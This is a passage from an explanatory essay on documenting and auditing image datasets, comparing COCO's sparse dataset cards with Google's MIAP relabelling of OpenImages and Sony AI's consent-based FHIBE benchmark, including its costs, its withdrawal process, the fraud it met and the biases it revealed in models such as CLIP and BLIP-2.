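Volunteers have not supplied the missing documentation. On Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models, one card for COCO still has the placeholder "[Dataset Name]" as its title. Sixteen of its fields, including those on annotators and biases, contain only "[More Information Needed]". Another contributor's *Dataset Card for MSCOCO* gives the licence but leaves the fields on annotators and biases blank. The description file in the site's *flickr30k* dataset is 23 bytes long.

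Some of these blanks would take minutes to fill. The annotation process field is empty on both COCO cards, although Chen and colleagues published their instructions to caption writers in 2015. A template therefore does not guarantee documentation, even when the information is public.

Newer datasets are better documented. By 2020, Gebru and colleagues could cite several academic datasets with datasheets, as well as trials of datasheets at Microsoft, Google and IBM. Product teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them through the other sections. They expect most dataset makers to write datasheets only if the task fits into their existing work.

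Researchers still treat datasheets as a standard to build on. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes extra questions about security, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet. This is evidence that people write and recommend datasheets, but not that datasheets change which datasets readers choose or reduce bias in the resulting models.

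### Labels that allow "unknown"

Researchers can add better labels to existing pictures. Schumann, Ricco and colleagues at Google did this for 100,000 pictures from OpenImages in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), and called the result More Inclusive Annotations for People (MIAP).

The original labeling process left some people without boxes. A classifier first suggested labels for each picture, and annotators confirmed or rejected them. Annotators then drew boxes around objects, using only the most specific labels. If a picture had the labels "person" and "woman" but not "man", they boxed the women and left out the men. In one wedding picture, the bride has a box but the groom does not, and in a military picture, a woman in uniform has no box. A person detector trained on these boxes might miss similar people in similar scenes.

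For MIAP, annotators drew boxes around everyone before judging gender. They could choose "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown". The guidelines included reminders that norms vary between cultures and that no single feature is decisive, along with examples that included women with short hair.

| Boxes | Original | MIAP | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predominantly feminine | 76,283 | 100,672 | 32% |
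| Predominantly masculine | 143,320 | 174,047 | 21% |
| Unknown | 138,267 | 179,612 | 30% |
| All | 357,870 | 454,331 | 27% |

The original method missed at least one person in about 30 per cent of the pictures. It seems to have missed women more often than men, perhaps because "girl" can mean a woman of any age while "boy" usually means a child. The new boxes lowered the ratio of masculine to feminine labels only from 1.9 to 1.7, because the pictures themselves show fewer women than men.

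Annotators marked the gender of 40 per cent of people as "unknown". The original figure of 39 per cent is not comparable, since it counts every box labelled just "person", whether or not the gender was clear. Forcing a choice would have turned all of the "unknown" labels into guesses. "Unknown" means that the picture does not show enough to judge gender, not that the person is non-binary. Schumann and colleagues left out a non-binary label because nobody can see gender identity in a photograph.

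MIAP's creators also set the gender of everyone labelled "young" to "unknown" in the released data, and they oppose using the labels to build gender classifiers. The dataset has no labels for skin tone.

### FHIBE

MIAP's annotators were still guessing about strangers who had not agreed to take part. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Alice Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony AI's attempt to avoid both problems. The dataset, FHIBE (Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark), has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas.

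Sony hired companies that recruit online workers, and each worker submitted up to ten photographs of themselves. They could use old pictures, and the oldest dates from 2011. They reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry, skin tone and hair, as well as what they were doing in the picture. Other annotators labeled only visible features, such as outlines, head pose and points on the body. Each label carries an anonymous code for its annotator, along with any demographics the annotator chose to disclose. Almost no earlier image dataset provides the annotator information called for in a data statement this fully.

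Sony's team asked for pronouns rather than gender identity. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang explains that people commonly make their pronouns public, while gender identity and sex can be much more sensitive. The team also asked for ancestry instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries. Sony collected height, weight, disability and pregnancy as well, but publishes only totals for these.

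Everyone pictured in Sony AI's FHIBE dataset signed a consent form, and the companies that collected the images had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that minimum. In about a tenth of the images, an image generator painted over bystanders, licence plates and other private details. According to *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), the team preferred this to blurring because it protects privacy better and keeps the scene intact.

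Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, describe how this works:

1. The participant asks Sony to delete some or all of the data.
2. Sony checks the participant's identity and removes the pictures within 30 days.
3. Where possible, it substitutes a picture of someone similar.
4. It releases a new version and tells every user to delete the old one.

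Withdrawal cannot undo research or software already based on the picture, and it depends on users deleting their copies. It still gives people far more control than those pictured in COCO have.

### Comparison with earlier datasets

Alice Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 datasets that researchers had used to study fairness. Most came from the web. Seven had been withdrawn by their makers, and only four include a statement that the people shown had consented. COCO was among the datasets with detailed outlines but little demographic information, none of it self-reported.

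The next table shows the percentage of pictures from each region. The figures for COCO and MIAP are estimates from an earlier study.

| Region | FHIBE | COCO | MIAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
| Europe | 4.4 | 34.2 | 36.2 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4.2 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| North America | 6.0 | 48.3 | 42.8 |

North America and Europe together account for 82.5 per cent of COCO, close to the 83 per cent estimated with the REVISE figures. This agreement gives some reassurance, but it isn't independent confirmation because the two estimates may share some data.

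FHIBE does not match the world's population either, because it overrepresents Africa, which has less than a fifth of the world's people. This is reasonable for a test set, which needs enough pictures of each group to measure how a model treats that group. But a model's average score on FHIBE would not predict its average score worldwide.

### The biases it revealed

The team used FHIBE to test existing models, including pose estimators, person detectors and outlining models trained on COCO. The detailed labels often helped explain gaps between groups. Face detectors did better on people who use "she" than on people who use "he", and baldness was part of the reason for one detector. Three models that check whether two pictures show the same face were less accurate for people who use "she", whose hairstyles varied more. Making these models less sensitive to hair might fix this without requiring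 more pictures of women.

Person detectors did better on darker-skinned people in FHIBE but on lighter-skinned people in FACET, an earlier test dataset. The FHIBE team found that detection depended heavily on how much of the body was visible. Among FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body, one detector had no statistically significant difference by skin tone, though the test could have missed a modest difference because this subset is smaller than the full dataset. As with Smith and colleagues' tests on COCO, apparent model bias can come partly from the pictures.

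The team also tested the image-and-text model CLIP and BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures. CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69 per cent of people who use "he" and 38 per cent of those who use "she". Alice Xiang and colleagues interpret this as treating men as the default person. COCO's caption writers tended to do something similar. CLIP also often misgendered people whose hair did not fit gender stereotypes, and it linked African and Asian ancestry with rural places.

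BLIP-2 sometimes described a person as likeable "because she is a woman". When asked about occupations, it sometimes answered "prostitute" or "drug dealer". When asked what crime a person had committed, a question these pictures could not answer, it gave toxic answers more often for people with darker skin or African or Asian ancestry. Leading questions encourage bad answers, but they do not explain why the answers differ between groups. Both models were several years old by 2025, so the results show what FHIBE can detect rather than how current models behave.

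Some groups in FHIBE are too small to test. Splitting the dataset by age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, and half of them have nine pictures or fewer.

### Cost and fraud

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, and kept little more than a third of them, so each published picture cost about $30. Checking, legal advice and a data platform added about $450,000, raising the total to $74 per published picture, excluding the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the project.

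The team rejected 6,868 pictures for quality problems and another 5,855 for faulty consent or copyright forms. It then removed 3,848 pictures of 1,718 people because it suspected that the people who sent them in were not the people shown, which left 2,017 people. Reviewers searched the web for pictures of 400 of those remaining, found 14 of them, and removed those 14 people. At the same rate, between 50 and 60 of the unchecked people would turn up online, although some may have posted their own pictures.

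The ethical rules may have attracted fraud. Minimum-wage rules gave people a reason to claim they lived in richer countries, and the recruiting companies paid more for groups that were hard to find. Removing the excluded pictures made the dataset more trustworthy but less balanced, because they more often showed older people, lighter skin, and European, American or Oceanian ancestry.

### What "diverse" means

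Hutiri and Hoag call FHIBE "demographically balanced" at the start of the datasheet, but later report that it has too many young people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and too few older and lighter-skinned people. The recruitment rules also excluded minors, people who did not pass an English test, and anyone living in mainland China, countries under US sanctions, or California, Illinois, Texas or Washington. Users can allow for these gaps only because Hutiri and Hoag documented them.

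Dora Zhao and colleagues argue in *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (2024) that dataset makers should define diversity and measure it before claiming it. MMLab's page, for example, describes DeepFashion's images as diverse because they range from posed shop pictures to customers' snapshots. The photography does vary in this way, but without a definition, a reader could easily think the claim is about the people or the clothes.

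Alice Xiang and colleagues did measure one kind of diversity, using the Vendi score. A neural network converts each of *n* pictures into numbers, and the similarities between all pairs form a table *K*. If *λ*₁ to *λ*ₙ are the eigenvalues of *K* / *n*, the score is

exp(−Σ *λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*).

It works as a count of effectively different pictures. A hundred identical pictures score 1, and a hundred with nothing in common score 100.

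| Dataset | Whole picture | People hidden | Only people visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | 69.6 | 31.2 | 28.7 |
| COCO | 86.2 | 53.6 | 33.5 |
| MIAP | 151.2 | 74.4 | 53.9 |

By the Vendi score, COCO is more diverse than FHIBE, even though more than four fifths of COCO's pictures come from two continents. Both results can be right because COCO shows people in more varied positions and scenes, while people in FHIBE tend to be close to the camera and in the centre. The score also depends on how the network measures similarity, which may have little to do with ancestry or culture. Dataset makers should therefore count the places their pictures come from to support a claim of geographical diversity, and might use the Vendi score to support a claim of varied scenes.

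FHIBE's lower visual variety probably makes it an easier test. Models did better on it than on web pictures for many tasks, so a good score does not guarantee that a model will work well on pictures of crowded streets.

### Objections

Labelling people by gender or race can do harm. Alice Xiang and colleagues argue that guessing these traits from pictures can entrench stereotypes and hurt people who are mislabelled. Schumann and colleagues say their labels help researchers detect unequal treatment, but acknowledge that they also perpetuate a binary idea of gender. Self-reported labels avoid wrong guesses, but Hutiri and Hoag warn that published pronouns could expose someone to discrimination in some countries.

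But if annotators had refused to guess anyone's gender or skin tone, nobody would know how few of COCO's pictures show darker-skinned women. Even Alice Xiang's team used these guessed labels to compare COCO with FHIBE, because COCO has no others. Guessing is easier to justify when researchers publish only totals and test results than when they put the labels into captions or use them to train a classifier. MIAP's creators oppose such classifiers and FHIBE's terms forbid them, but the ban is hard to enforce once someone has downloaded the data.

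Another objection is that datasets based on consent are too small to train on. FHIBE does not resolve this, since its terms ban training except for methods that detect or reduce bias. At $30 a picture, collecting as many pictures as COCO's training set contains would cost about $3.5 million before checking and staff, which a large company could afford. Matching LAION-400M would cost about $12 billion. Collecting pictures with consent in this way is therefore realistic for datasets of COCO's size, but not for the web-scale collections that many newer models are trained on. Smaller sets can still be useful in training, as the African fashion pictures were.

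FHIBE also cannot replace COCO or Flickr30K in captioning. It has labels rather than written descriptions, so researchers cannot use it to study how people describe one another. It would not suit fashion research well either, because the team removed pictures with prominent logos, which excluded many ordinary clothes.

The last objection is that documentation does not change the data. Gebru and colleagues agree that datasheets are not a complete solution to bias, and they do not intend them as proof of what a dataset contains. For example, one passage in FHIBE's datasheet mistakenly lists gender identity and biological sex among the traits that participants reported. The detailed list has only pronouns, and Xiang has said that the team did not collect the other two.

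For COCO, a datasheet would come too late to change which pictures Lin's team chose or what Chen's team told the caption writers. It could still list unsuitable tasks for users to avoid. This objection is much weaker for a new dataset, because its makers can still act on the datasheet's questions. For example, a team that had to record its instructions for describing strangers might notice that it had none while there was still time to write them.
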